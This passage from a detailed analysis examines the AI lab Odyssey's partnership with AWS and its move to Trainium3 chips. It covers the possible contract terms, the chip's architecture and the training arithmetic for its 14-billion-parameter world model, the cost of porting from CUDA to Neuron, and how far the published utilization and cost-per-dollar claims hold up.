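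According to Crusoe, Odyssey first talked to hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) and met "rigid, multi-year contracts" and a lack of transparency. Crusoe doesn't name these companies, so AWS may or may not have been one of them, and Crusoe has an interest in making its larger competitors look bad. Crusoe offered a contract that let Odyssey increase its commitments as its needs grew, so Odyssey did make commitments but could start small.

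Crusoe also puts a figure on the value of flexibility. If Odyssey had been forced to pay all the time for the most computing it ever needed, its costs would have been up to 4.4 times higher. Assuming the same price per chip, its average use was then as low as

1 ÷ 4.4 ≈ 23%

of its peak. A lab with such uneven demand has a reason to use two clouds. It can commit to a steady amount at one, where a long contract earns a lower price, and rent extra capacity at the other when a large training run comes up. AWS could be Odyssey's preferred provider under such a plan without Crusoe losing all its business. Whether Odyssey works this way is not public.

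### The terms nobody has published

A larger minimum spending commitment would leave Odyssey less to spend with other providers. Suppose that Odyssey spends half of its $310 million on computing over three years, or about $52 million a year (the half and the three years are invented). A minimum of $10 million a year at AWS would let it do most of its computing elsewhere, while a minimum of $45 million would make AWS close to an exclusive provider. If Nvidia GPUs rented from AWS counted towards the total, even a large minimum would be no evidence of a commitment to Trainium.

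Odyssey probably agreed to a minimum spend. Amazon had more demand for Trainium than it could easily meet, and suppliers in that position normally favour customers who promise to pay. FTC staff also found large spending commitments in the bigger partnerships they studied. But Odyssey had already complained about rigid contracts, and with $310 million coming in and several chip suppliers interested in it, it could probably bargain for a modest minimum.

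The contract's length would affect how tightly any minimum commitment binds Odyssey. A one-year agreement would be close to an extended trial. Over five years, Amazon would probably release several new generations of Trainium, and Odyssey would want the right to move to each of them. Without that right, it could end up paying for old chips while competitors rented newer ones.

Customers who reserve chips generally pay for them even if they don't use them. If Odyssey reserved a large block of Trainium3, training Odyssey-3 there may have been the obvious choice simply because it had already paid for the chips. If it rents them by the hour, each further training run on Trainium is better evidence that its engineers like the chip.

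The effect of a discount would also depend on what it covers. A discount on everything AWS sells would encourage Odyssey to use AWS but leave it free to pick the best chip, while a discount on Trainium alone would encourage it to use Trainium even for work better suited to an Nvidia GPU.

Amazon may also have supplied credits for AWS services, which cloud companies often give to start-ups. Credits would let Odyssey try Trainium at little cost, so its early use would be weaker evidence of what it will do once they run out. If Amazon paid for some of its shares in credits, Odyssey could spend part of the $310 million only on AWS services and would have less cash for Crusoe or anyone else. There is no sign that this happened, but the announcement does not rule it out.

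Finally, nobody outside the two companies knows on what terms Odyssey could leave. It might be free to go if Amazon delivers chips late, if Trainium performs worse than promised, or if another cloud makes a better offer. AWS would then have to stay competitive to remain the preferred provider. Alternatively, Odyssey might owe the rest of its minimum when it leaves, in which case it could still be paying AWS years later.

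## How a world model runs on Trainium3, and what switching costs

Odyssey-3 is the first finished model that Odyssey has publicly linked to Trainium3. According to 송's account of re:Invent, it was trained on that chip and has 14 billion parameters. Cameron called that large for a world model but small next to the leading language models, which have trillions. *Odyssey-3 基础世界模型登场* (杨, 2026), which described the model in October, gives neither its size nor its training chip. Amazon's June article partly supports the claim about the chip, because it reported a measurement of Odyssey's work on Trainium3. Odyssey's engineers had therefore probably started using the chip before the partnership became public.

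### Odyssey-3

杨 describes Odyssey-3 as an autoregressive diffusion transformer. Like Odyssey's earlier models, it predicts each frame from past ones ("autoregressive") by removing noise in steps ("diffusion"). A transformer is a neural network built around attention, a calculation that relates each part of the input to the others. Odyssey offers a standard version, which balances physical accuracy against cost, and a more accurate Pro version. It is unclear which has 14 billion parameters.

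Odyssey trained a general model on video and then adapted it to robot arms, humanoids, drones and cars. Song calls the adaptation "few-shot", meaning that the model learned each machine's camera angles and possible movements from a number of examples that is small by the standards of robotics. Popa reports tens of hours of demonstrations for the robot arms and about 20 hours of data for a car that drove on real roads in India, whereas a conventional self-driving system may learn from hundreds of thousands of hours. Because the adaptation used so little data, nearly all of the computing probably went into the general model.

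The results are promising. The robot arms recovered from mistakes that were not in their demonstrations, such as a missed grasp. Odyssey-3 Pro also scored 66.1 on Physics-IQ Verified, a benchmark in which a model continues videos of real physics experiments. Odyssey said this was the highest score on the leaderboard. But the score counts the best of eight attempts at each task, whereas a robot has to act on a single prediction. These results also aren't evidence about Trainium3, because the same model trained on Nvidia's chips should behave much the same. The choice of chip mainly affects how long training takes and how much it costs.

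### Inside the chip

A Trainium3 chip has eight large cores, each with its own working memory and a matrix unit, which is a grid of 128 × 128 multipliers. To multiply two matrices, the core loads part of one into the grid, where each multiplier holds one number, and then streams the other matrix through. Each multiplier multiplies the numbers that arrive by the one it holds and adds the result to a running sum. The core therefore fetches a number once and uses it many times.

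The grid runs at 2.4 billion cycles a second. A multiplication and an addition count as two operations, so with 16-bit numbers one core can do at most

128 × 128 × 2 × 2.4 billion ≈ 79 trillion operations per second.

AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture Guide for NKI*, a manual for programmers, gives the same figure. With 8-bit numbers, each multiplier handles four pairs per cycle and the peak rises to 315 trillion. An 8-bit number can take only 256 values, which is very coarse for a model whose numbers range from tiny to large. Trainium3 therefore uses a format called MXFP8, in which every 32 numbers share a scale factor. A group of tiny numbers gets a small scale and a group of large ones gets a large scale, so both keep some detail.

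Each core also has units for simpler arithmetic, such as averages and exponentials, and 32 mebibytes of fast working memory. A separate 2-mebibyte memory holds the running sums. Everything else, including most of the model, is stored in the 144 gibibytes of high-bandwidth memory next to the processor. AWS's *Trainium3 Architecture* puts its speed at 4.9 terabytes per second, though the programmers' guide gives 4.7.

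At 8-bit precision the whole chip can do 2,517 trillion operations per second. Dividing by the memory speed gives

2,517 ÷ 4.9 ≈ 514 operations per byte.

If a calculation does fewer than about 500 operations per byte it fetches, the matrix units spend part of their time waiting for data. Much of the work of programming the chip is keeping data in the small working memory for as long as it is useful.

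### The 144-chip UltraServer

AWS joins up to 144 of these chips into a system called an UltraServer, made up of 36 servers with four chips each. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

| | One chip | UltraServer with 144 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Peak at 8-bit precision | 2.5 petaflops | 362 petaflops |
| Peak at 16-bit precision | 0.67 petaflops | 96.6 petaflops |
| High-bandwidth memory | 144 GiB | 20,736 GiB |
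| Memory speed | 4.9 TB/s | 706 TB/s |
| Network to other UltraServers | 200 Gb/s | 28,800 Gb/s |

The UltraServer figures come from AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture*. The 362 petaflops Amazon advertises apply only to a lab that trains at 8-bit precision. At 16 bits the system reaches little more than a quarter of that, and each Trainium3 chip is barely faster than a Trainium2, at 671 trillion operations per second compared with 667 trillion. AWS's documents also give inconsistent figures for Trainium3's 16-bit peak, because eight cores at 79 trillion each add up to only 632 trillion. That 6% gap affects any performance figure reported as a share of the peak.

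Many labs still train at 16 bits. *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, says that Anthropic has the skill to train at 8 bits but that the average practitioner knows only 16-bit training. Odyssey hasn't said which precision it uses.

The chips in an UltraServer exchange data through switches at up to 2.56 terabytes per second per chip, counting both directions. AWS calls the network "all-to-all", but Patel and colleagues found that with the first switches, a message between two chips might pass through as many as four of them. An air-cooled version has 64 chips and is rated at 161 petaflops at 8-bit precision and 43 at 16-bit. Patel and colleagues expected most of the Trainium3 chips installed in 2026 to go into this version, so Odyssey may well have trained on the smaller system.

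### How it differs from a GPU

An Nvidia GPU divides its work among more than a hundred small cores, while Trainium3 uses eight large ones. Large cores need less coordination, which suits the big, regular matrix products in AI models, but they are less efficient when the matrices are small or awkwardly shaped. For example, a matrix 64 numbers wide fills only half of a 128-wide grid.

Trainium3 also has separate cores for communication. On a GPU, the cores that do the model's arithmetic also run the programs that send data to other chips, so engineers have to decide how many cores to assign to each job. Patel and colleagues consider Trainium's separate cores a real advantage, because only very skilled users divide a GPU's cores well. Trainium3 can also send data straight from one chip's working memory to another's, without going through the slower high-bandwidth memory.

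Nvidia's closest equivalent to the UltraServer is the GB300 NVL72, which has 72 GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator* found the two systems equally fast in 8-bit arithmetic, while the UltraServer had about half of Nvidia's speed at 16 bits and a third at 4 bits. Amazon needs twice as many chips to match Nvidia's 8-bit speed. That is no drawback for a customer if the chips are cheap enough, although a program has to divide its work among more of them.

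### One training step

Odyssey has not published its training code. The steps below are standard for this type of model, and the frame size is invented.

Training begins with a separate network that compresses each video frame into a small set of tokens, because a frame has far too many pixels for the main model to process one by one. Each token is a list of numbers that describes one patch of the picture. At 256 tokens per frame, a minute of video with 1,200 frames becomes 307,200 tokens. A lab can compress its videos in advance on cheaper chips, so this step need not move to Trainium.

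The training program then adds random noise to the tokens and trains the model to recover the clean ones. Trainium3 can generate the noise on the chip and save the state of its random number generator. Engineers can then repeat a faulty step with exactly the same noise, which makes the cause much easier to find.

Next comes attention. For each token the model calculates how relevant every other token is, turns these scores into weights and takes a weighted average of the information in the other tokens. If a hand moves in front of a red cup, attention over space relates the hand to the table beside it, and attention over time links the hidden cup to earlier frames in which it was visible. A token with score s gets the weight

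exp(s − m) ÷ (the sum of exp(s′ − m) over all scores s′),

where m is the highest score. Subtracting m keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the chip to represent.

The matrix units calculate the scores and the averages, but other units have to calculate the exponentials, and if those are slow, the matrix units have to wait. Trainium3 therefore has an instruction that calculates exponentials four times as fast as the older instruction and also does the subtraction and the sum. AWS added it for long texts, but long videos should benefit too, since they also produce enormous numbers of scores.

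If every token in the minute of video attends to every other, there are 307,200², or about 94 billion, pairs to score. A causal model can skip the pairs in which a token would draw on a later frame, which removes about half. A cheaper design attends over space and time separately. Each token first attends to the others in its own frame and then to tokens at the same position in other frames, which gives

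1,200 × 256² + 256 × 1,200² ≈ 447 million pairs,

about 210 times fewer. The disadvantage is that information about an object that moves across the picture has to travel by a less direct route. It isn't known which design Odyssey uses.

The tokens also pass through large matrix products with the model's parameters. A common estimate for the operations needed, including those that work out how to improve the parameters, is six per parameter per token. For Odyssey-3 and one minute of video this gives

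6 × 14 billion × 307,200 ≈ 26 million billion operations,

not counting attention. An UltraServer running at its peak would need about 0.27 seconds for this at 16 bits, or 0.07 seconds at 8 bits. Real runs take longer, because no system stays at its peak throughout.

Finally, the chips must average their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter, before the next step. The gradients differ because different groups of chips work on different videos. At 16 bits, the gradients for 14 billion parameters take up 28 gigabytes, and with a common method each chip sends about twice that. This takes about 44 milliseconds at the full speed of the links inside an UltraServer, but would take more than two seconds over the network between UltraServers. Programs therefore average the gradients within each UltraServer first and send much less data over the slower network. The communication cores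 can do part of this while the matrix units are still calculating.

Training Odyssey-3 takes more memory than one chip has. For each parameter, the program usually stores the parameter itself, its gradient, a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages, which together take about 16 bytes. That comes to 224 gigabytes for the whole model, and one chip holds about 155. The program therefore has to divide the data among several chips, which adds more communication.

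Most of this work suits Trainium3 well because the matrices are large, the clips can all have the same length, and the order of operations is known in advance. The chip is less suited to experiments. Chen and Patel (2026) write in another SemiAnalysis article, *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, that Trainium was historically weak for research because researchers keep changing their models and so need software that supports many operations. A lab like Odyssey, which is still working out how to build world models, does a lot of this research.

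### Generating frames in real time

If Odyssey-3 had to run in real time at 22 frames a second, like Odyssey-2 Pro, it would have about 45 milliseconds per frame. Suppose it used the same 256 tokens per frame and four steps of noise removal (both numbers are invented). Each step takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, or 7.2 trillion operations. One chip at its 16-bit peak would need about 11 milliseconds for each step and 43 for all four, leaving almost no time for attention, turning the tokens back into a picture or network delays. At 8 bits, all four steps would take about 11 milliseconds, so whether the game is playable could depend on using lower precision.

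A world model depends less than a chatbot on serving many users together to make good use of Trainium3's matrix units. At 8 bits, the chip takes about 2.9 milliseconds to read 14 billion parameters from memory. A world model uses each parameter for all 256 tokens of the frame, and in this example the arithmetic takes about as long as the reading. A language model of the same size writing one token for one user would need the same read but only about a hundredth of a millisecond of arithmetic, so the matrix units would be idle most of the time.

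Memory is a bigger problem. A causal model normally stores results from earlier frames to avoid recalculating them, and this store grows as the game continues. Each player needs a separate store, so a chip that could easily generate frames for several players may not have enough memory for all their stored results.

Dividing each frame among several chips would speed up its generation, but the chips would then have to exchange small amounts of data many times per frame. For such small messages, the link's delay matters more than its bandwidth. Trainium3's direct transfers between working memories reduce this delay, but extra switches on the route add to it. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) lists real-time tasks among those the chip was designed for, but AWS has since added Trainium3SR, the faster-inference version that Dotson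 reported on.

Some robots can tolerate more delay than a game. 송 reports that Cameron expects factories, which need speed and reliability, to connect their robots over Ethernet and Wi-Fi, and thinks household robots can move slowly. Moving slowly may work for folding laundry, but a humanoid that starts to fall can't wait for a response from a distant data centre and would need some fast control on board.

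### Moving from CUDA to Neuron

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs, and Neuron is the equivalent for Trainium. Most researchers rarely write code for either directly. They use PyTorch, a free toolkit in which they describe a model as a series of operations, and PyTorch uses CUDA or Neuron to run them. How hard it is to switch therefore depends mainly on how well PyTorch works with the new chip.

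Until recently, PyTorch worked poorly with Trainium. Amazon relied on an add-on called PyTorch/XLA, which recorded a long series of operations and compiled them together before running them. Researchers had to insert special markers in their code and use unfamiliar commands to divide a model among chips. In December 2025, AWS announced native PyTorch support, which can run each operation as soon as the program reaches it, as on a GPU. This lets an engineer stop at a suspicious line and inspect the result.

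In principle, the main change to a program is now to replace "cuda" with "neuron" wherever it selects the chip. AWS promises "no rewrites" on its product page. That is realistic for ordinary models, but Patel and colleagues listed gaps in the software's first version. For instance, its compiler could not handle some loops, or choices that depended on the data. The software also presented each chip as at least four separate devices, each with at most 36 gigabytes of memory. A 16-bit copy of Odyssey-3, at 28 gigabytes, would barely fit on one. On an H100, a researcher has 80 gigabytes before having to split a model. AWS planned to let users treat the whole chip as one device by mid-2026.

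A lab that wants the chip's full speed also needs kernels, the small low-level programs that carry out single operations such as attention. On Trainium, engineers write them through the Neuron Kernel Interface, or NKI. For an 8-bit matrix product, a kernel has to:

1. cut the two matrices into blocks of at most 128 × 512 and 512 × 512 numbers;
2. arrange the numbers in working memory so that each group of four that the grid multiplies together is side by side;
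3. supply a table of scale factors for each block;
4. start loading the next block before the current one is finished, so that the grid doesn't have to wait.

A GPU kernel does similar things with different block sizes and layouts, so engineers have to redesign it rather than translate it line by line. By AWS's own estimates, hand-written kernels got about 40% more work out of Trainium3 on dense text models than automatically compiled code did. According to the programmers' guide, several new hardware features, such as priorities for different kinds of data traffic, were not yet available through NKI, so even kernel writers could not use them.

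Odyssey would also have had to check that its model learned properly on the new chip. Computers round numbers, so two chips that add the same numbers in a different order can get different results. In a common 16-bit format, for example, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, so adding 1 to 256 twice gives 256, while adding the two 1s first gives 258. Such differences are usually harmless, but a faulty kernel can produce errors that look similar. Engineers typically run the same data through both versions of a model, compare the results layer by layer and then check that training progresses at the same rate. A world model also needs a longer test, because its small errors build up from frame to frame.

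There is little public evidence of how much work this took Odyssey. Diamant said the lab needed little help from Amazon, which suggests that a small team can manage it, but his remark comes from an advertisement for the chip and concerns a customer with unusually skilled engineers.

### SemiAnalysis's test

On 23 October 2026, Chen and Patel gave a more independent view, based on a couple of weeks that SemiAnalysis engineers spent working with Trainium3. The engineers used the new PyTorch support and TorchTitan, a PyTorch library for training large models. Chen and Patel called the experience "great" and said that Amazon's team was improving the software quickly with help from AI coding agents. They also reported a couple of bugs and judged Neuron "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem".

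The testers were especially impressed with Neuron's profiler, which shows what each part of the chip is doing at every moment. They thought it much better than Nvidia's or AMD's. A good profiler makes kernels easier to write because an engineer can see whether the matrix units are waiting for memory, another chip or a slow exponential calculation. Amazon also uses up to 80,000 processor cores to test the software automatically, which should catch many faults before customers do.

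A couple of weeks is long enough to find out whether the tools work, but not to find out how often a training run of several months would fail. Odyssey had also opened its preview of Odyssey-3 on 8 October, so it must have trained the model on earlier software than the version SemiAnalysis praised. Its engineers probably had a harder time than a lab switching now would.

Switching pays off sooner for a lab that spends more on computing. If it costs $3 million in engineers' time and cuts the computing bill by 25% (both figures are invented), the lab breaks even after

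$3 million ÷ 0.25 = $12 million

of computing at the old price. A lab that spends $50 million a year would get there in about three months. One that spends $2 million would need six years, by which time the chips would be out of date.

### What Odyssey could take elsewhere

If Odyssey later wanted to leave Trainium, it could take some of its work along and would have to redo the rest.

| Work | Does it carry over? |
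|---|---|
| Training data and trained parameters | Yes, though the parameters may need converting to another number format |
| PyTorch code that describes the model | Mostly, if it avoids commands specific to Neuron |
| Tests of accuracy and physical realism | Yes, but engineers must run them again on the new chip |
| Plan for dividing the model among chips | Partly, because memory and links differ |
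| NKI kernels | No, although the ideas behind them may help |
| Experience with Neuron's bugs and profiler | Very little |

The data and the trained model are the most valuable things to move, and also the easiest. MXFP8 is an open industry standard, so even a model trained in that format isn't tied to Amazon. Native PyTorch support has made switching easier in both directions, since code that needs few changes to run on Trainium also needs few to run on a GPU again.

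The kernels are the main source of lock-in. CUDA kernels tie a lab to Nvidia too, but many clouds rent out Nvidia's GPUs, whereas only AWS rented out Trainium as of April 2026. Any NKI kernels Odyssey's engineers write therefore tie the lab to one cloud as well as one chip. PyTorch's developers are working on Helion, a higher-level kernel language that could reduce this lock-in by producing both NKI and GPU code. Even engineers who stay with Amazon will have to retune their kernels for Trainium4, because it will have a different balance of computing performance and memory speed. Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, will have ten times Trainium3's computing performance but only five times its memory speed, according to 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026).

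A lab that leaves Nvidia gives up some conveniences. Nvidia supplies its own world model, Cosmos 3, in packages already optimised for its GPUs. Cosmos 3 also generates video by diffusion, so Nvidia's engineers have been working on many of the operations Odyssey needs.

Odyssey said it would use Trainium "in addition to other chips", which suggests that it intends to keep a working GPU version of its software. Maintaining both versions costs more, because engineers have to test every change to a model on both systems and may have to write some kernels twice. But it lets Odyssey move work to GPUs if Amazon raises its prices or runs short of chips. If Odyssey stops maintaining the GPU version, each new model built only for Trainium will make it more expensive to switch back.

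## What the utilization and cost figures show

Moving to Trainium makes financial sense for Odyssey if the chip does more useful work per dollar than Nvidia's chips. Odyssey and Amazon have published three figures that suggest it does. In June 2026 Amazon reported that Odyssey had reached 80% model FLOP utilization on Trainium3. At re:Invent in December, the two companies reported utilization of more than 85% in the most demanding part of the work and a 3.5-fold improvement in performance per dollar. Both companies benefit if these numbers impress other labs, and neither has released the measurements behind them.

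### Model FLOP utilization

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one addition or one multiplication. Model FLOP utilization, or MFU, is the share of the chips' peak arithmetic that goes into calculations the model itself requires:

MFU = (operations the model requires per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak operations per second per chip).

For example, training a 14-billion-parameter model takes about 84 billion operations per token, at an estimated six per parameter. A server that trains on 60,000 tokens a second is therefore doing about 5 petaflops of required work. If it has four Trainium3 chips, its 8-bit peak is about 10 petaflops, so its MFU is 50%.

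Programs often do more arithmetic than the model requires. To work out how to adjust the parameters, a training program needs the intermediate results from every layer of the model, and for long videos these may not fit in memory. The program can throw them away and calculate them again later. Hardware FLOP utilization counts this repeated work, but MFU leaves it out because it doesn't get the training finished any sooner. Two of the six operations per parameter belong to the first pass through the model, so repeating that whole pass brings the total to eight. A hardware utilization of 80% would then correspond to an MFU of

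80% × 6 ÷ 8 = 60%.

Monitoring tools often report an even looser measure, the share of time in which a chip is doing anything. A chip can score 100% on this while half of its multipliers sit idle because the matrices are too narrow to fill the grid.

Amazon called Odyssey's 80% figure MFU, but explained it as the share of peak performance "actually realized during a real workload", which also fits hardware utilization. Amazon's chip engineers know the difference, so the figure is probably MFU. Still, it comes from a promotional article, and a lab that trains on long videos is likely to recompute a good deal, which counts toward hardware utilization but not MFU.

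### Amazon's 80%

Amazon compared Odyssey's 80% with a range of 40–50%, which it called "well-optimized" in the body of the article and the industry average in the summary at the top. Both descriptions can be right only if the average lab is well optimized. Lambda (2025), a company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, collected published figures of 38–43% for Meta's Llama 3 405B, 46% for Google's PaLM and up to 47% for Megatron-LM, Nvidia's training software. All three come from large companies with expert engineers, so 40–50% looks like a fair range for well-optimized training, and the industry average is probably lower.

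It is less useful for estimating what Odyssey would have achieved on Nvidia's chips. Llama 3 405B has 29 times as many parameters as Odyssey-3, and Meta trained it on thousands of GPUs, which had to spend time exchanging data. A smaller model needs fewer chips and can more easily reach a high MFU on any hardware. The best comparison would be the same Odyssey model on the B200s that the lab used in the spring, but Odyssey hasn't published one. Amazon didn't name the model it measured. Odyssey-3 came out four months later, as Popa reported, so the 80% may be for an early version of it or for another model.

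Amazon also left out the precision, the number of chips and the length of the run. The precision matters most, because Trainium3's peak speed is almost four times higher at 8 bits than at 16. Each chip was doing about 2 petaflops of useful work if Odyssey trained at 8 bits, but only 0.54 if it trained at 16.

It is easier to reach 80% at 16 bits. To keep the matrix units busy, the chip has to do about 270 operations for each 16-bit number it fetches from memory, compared with about 510 for each 8-bit number. Labs that train at 8 bits also tend to keep some calculations, often including attention, at 16 bits. Suppose that 10% of the arithmetic stays at 16 bits, where each operation takes 3.75 times as long. Then even a chip that never had to wait for data would reach only

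1 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1 × 3.75) ≈ 78%

of its 8-bit peak. Odyssey could have avoided this by doing nearly everything at 8 bits, but the likelier explanation is that the 80% refers to 16-bit training.

The number of chips matters because a test on one chip, or even one UltraServer, doesn't use the slower network that a larger run depends on.

Diamant told Amazon's writers that Trainium can hold 80% for long periods without overheating, which he said many competing chips can't do. A chip that gets too hot does have to slow down, which puts its true peak below the advertised one. But Amazon published no temperatures or records of a long run. Long runs also lose time to hardware failures and to saving copies of the model. A system that reaches 80% while working but is idle a tenth of the time averages 72%.

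Utilization of 80% is still plausible. At re:Invent 2025, Jonathan Gray of Anthropic showed kernels that kept Trainium3's matrix units 90% utilized, according to DEV Community's *AWS re:Invent 2025*. A world model spends most of its arithmetic on large matrix products, so a team with kernels that good could get fairly close to 80% overall if it kept slower operations and communication from holding up the matrix units.

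### More than 85% in the heaviest part

AWS scheduled Cameron and Diamant to speak in the same keynote on 3 December 2026. 송 reports that Odyssey and AWS had raised utilization above 85% in the most compute-intensive part of the work. This figure isn't comparable with the one from June, because 송 doesn't call it MFU, and the Korean word in the article, 가동률, can also mean the share of time that a machine is running. 송 also doesn't give a starting figure, the precision, the number of chips or the duration.

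Even if the 85% is an MFU, it covers only the part of the work that suits the chip best. Suppose that this part contains 80% of the model's operations and that the rest runs at 30% of the peak. The overall figure is then

1 ÷ (0.80 ÷ 0.85 + 0.20 ÷ 0.30) ≈ 62%.

The slow part has a large effect because it takes up so much time. If it contained only 5% of the operations, the overall figure would be 78%. Odyssey's whole-run utilization could therefore have risen, fallen or stayed the same between June and December.

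The increase in utilization could also come from dividing by a different peak. AWS's documents imply two 16-bit peaks for Trainium3, 671 and 632 trillion operations per second. A chip performing 537 trillion operations per second is at 80% of the first and 85% of the second.

### How long a training run would take

A worked example gives an idea of how much utilization matters. Take a model the size of Odyssey-3 and train it on one trillion tokens. At 256 tokens per frame and 20 frames a second, that is about 54,000 hours of video. (The number of tokens and the frame size are invented, because Odyssey has published neither.) The training needs

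6 × 14 billion × 1 trillion = 8.4 × 10²² operations.

One UltraServer with 144 chips has a peak of 362 petaflops (3.62 × 10¹⁷ operations per second) at 8 bits and 96.6 petaflops at 16 bits.

| Precision | At 80% utilization | At 45% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 3.4 days | 6.0 days |
| 16-bit | 12.6 days | 22.4 days |

Raising MFU from 45% to 80% cuts the time by almost half. Precision has a bigger effect. A mediocre 8-bit run at 45% finishes in less than half the time of an excellent 16-bit run at 80%, so a lab that cares about speed should not maximize MFU for its own sake.

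These times are too short for most video models because the rule of six leaves out attention. The cost of attention depends on the model's shape. With 40 layers and a width of 5,120 numbers per token, which are plausible values for a model of this size, training takes about

12 × 40 × 5,120 ≈ 2.5 million

attention operations for each pair of tokens. In a one-minute clip of 307,200 tokens, a causal model that relates every token to all the earlier ones has an average of 153,600 pairs per token. That comes to 377 billion operations per token, on top of the 84 billion that the rule counts. The 3.4-day run would take more than 18 days at the same utilization. With the cheaper design that handles space and time separately, attention adds only about 2 billion operations per token, or 2.5%.

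Attention also makes MFU figures harder to compare. A causal model can skip about half of the token pairs, but some common training code counts them all. This makes little difference for language models with short texts. For the one-minute clip, including every pair would raise the count from 461 billion operations per token to 839 billion, so a true MFU of 44% would appear as 80%. There is no sign that Odyssey counted this way, and the error would be negligible if it uses the design that needs less compute. But its 80% is hard to compare with a language model's figure without knowing how the lab counted.

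### From utilization to work per dollar

Amazon concluded from the 80% that Odyssey gets nearly twice as much useful computing per dollar as it would on typical infrastructure. That doesn't follow from utilization alone. Work per dollar depends on three things:

useful work per dollar = MFU × peak ÷ price.

The ratio of 80% to 45% is about 1.8, so Odyssey gets 1.8 times the work per dollar only if both chips cost the same per unit of peak arithmetic. If the other chip were 44% cheaper per unit, the advantage would disappear. Buyers can use the same reasoning to negotiate prices. SemiAnalysis' *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* describes a type of Google Cloud server whose MFU was 10–20% worse than average, depending on the model, and concludes that customers should pay 10–20% less for it.

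The formula needs a rental price, but no public one is known for Trainium3, and Odyssey's own price is confidential. The nearest substitute is an estimate of total cost, which spreads the cost of buying and running a chip over the hours it is in use. EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026) gives this as $1.05 an hour for a Trainium3 chip and $2.31 for a chip in Nvidia's GB300 NVL72. At those rates, a 144-chip UltraServer costs about $151 an hour and the 72-chip Nvidia system costs about $166, or about 10% more.

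The two systems have about the same peak at 8 bits, while the UltraServer has about half of Nvidia's peak at 16 bits. If Odyssey reaches 80% on Trainium3 and would reach 45% on the GB300, Trainium's advantage in work per dollar is

- 1.8 × 1.1 ≈ 2.0 times at 8 bits;
- 1.8 × 1.1 × 0.5 ≈ 1.0 times at 16 bits.

At 16 bits, Odyssey's high utilization would only offset Trainium3's low peak performance. Amazon's claim of nearly double is about right for 8-bit training, but the 80% figure probably comes from 16-bit training, where Trainium3 may have no advantage. This estimate is rough. If Odyssey reached only 35% utilization on the GB300, Trainium would be about 25% ahead even at 16 bits, and a discount from Amazon would increase its lead.

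At $151 an hour, the example run would cost about $12,000 at 8 bits and 80% utilization, and $81,000 at 16 bits and 45%. Even the higher figure is less than 0.03% of the $310 million Odyssey has just raised. Odyssey's real bill must be much larger, since it includes attention computation, failed experiments and probably far more than a trillion tokens. Odyssey also pays the cloud provider's profit margin.

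### The 3.5-fold improvement

The second figure from re:Invent is harder to interpret. 송 reports that performance per dollar improved 3.5 times, citing the two companies' presentation, but gives no baseline, and at least three baselines could produce roughly this number. It also isn't clear whether the improvement was in training or inference.

Odyssey may have compared its final code with its first attempt on the same chip. Raising utilization from 24% to 85% increases throughput by a factor of 3.5 at the same price. That would be an achievement for its engineers, but not evidence that Trainium3 is cheaper than a GPU.

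The baseline may have been 16-bit training on Nvidia's chips. With the total costs above, going from a GB300 at 16 bits and 45% utilization to Trainium3 at 8 bits and 80% utilization gives a factor of about 3.7. Half of that would come from the change in precision, which Odyssey could also have made on Nvidia's chips.

Or Odyssey may have compared the prices it actually paid. It had used older chips, H100s and H200s, and rented at least some of them from Crusoe. A company that moves from old chips at one cloud to new chips at another, perhaps with a discount from an investor, could easily see its costs fall by two-thirds. Another lab might not save as much.

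Prices may soon become easier to compare. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027 instead of only renting it out. The paper describes competing chip makers' markups as "huge". Amazon's low costs let it charge less than Nvidia, though it could also keep the difference as profit.

### SemiAnalysis's inference tests

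The most detailed outside measurements come from SemiAnalysis and cover language models. Faisal (2026) reported in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* that on 25 November 2026 Amazon submitted its first Trainium3 results to AgentX, SemiAnalysis's test of how well chips run AI agents. AgentX replays real sessions with coding agents. Its first dataset came from 393 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the median request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens.

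*AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) plots performance per dollar against the speed at which users receive output. At every speed, Trainium3 delivered more performance per dollar than every other accelerator tested except Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin. EconoTimes puts the advantage over the GB300 at up to 2.28 times, for a language model with 744 billion parameters running at 4-bit precision.

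Nearly all of this advantage comes from the chip's lower cost. The ratio of total costs is 2.31 ÷ 1.05 = 2.2, and multiplying it by the 4% lead in EconoTimes' headline gives almost exactly 2.28, so the 4% appears to be the difference in output per chip. Chen and colleagues argue that both the chip's design and Amazon's cheap supply chain matter, and the near-tie in output per chip supports them. An UltraServer has twice as many chips as Nvidia's system but a third of its 4-bit peak, so each Trainium3 roughly matched a GPU with six times its rated peak.

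A chip can do that only if arithmetic isn't the main bottleneck. Generating text one token at a time mostly requires reading data from memory, and Chen and colleagues found that Trainium3 is unusually good at this. In their tests of individual parts, the chip reached full memory speed even when moving data in small pieces, which Nvidia's GPUs could not do. They had calculated in advance how each part should perform, and concluded that the chip behaves "the way the physics says it should". This makes Odyssey's 80% figure more believable, because it suggests good kernels can get close to the chip's theoretical limits.

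World models depend more on arithmetic than chatbots do, so a world model wouldn't necessarily run 2.28 times more cheaply. At 16 bits, a GB300 chip has about four times Trainium3's peak arithmetic speed for 2.2 times the cost. An arithmetic-heavy model would run more cheaply on Nvidia's chip unless it used that chip much less efficiently than Trainium3. At 8 bits, the two chips cost about the same per unit of peak speed.

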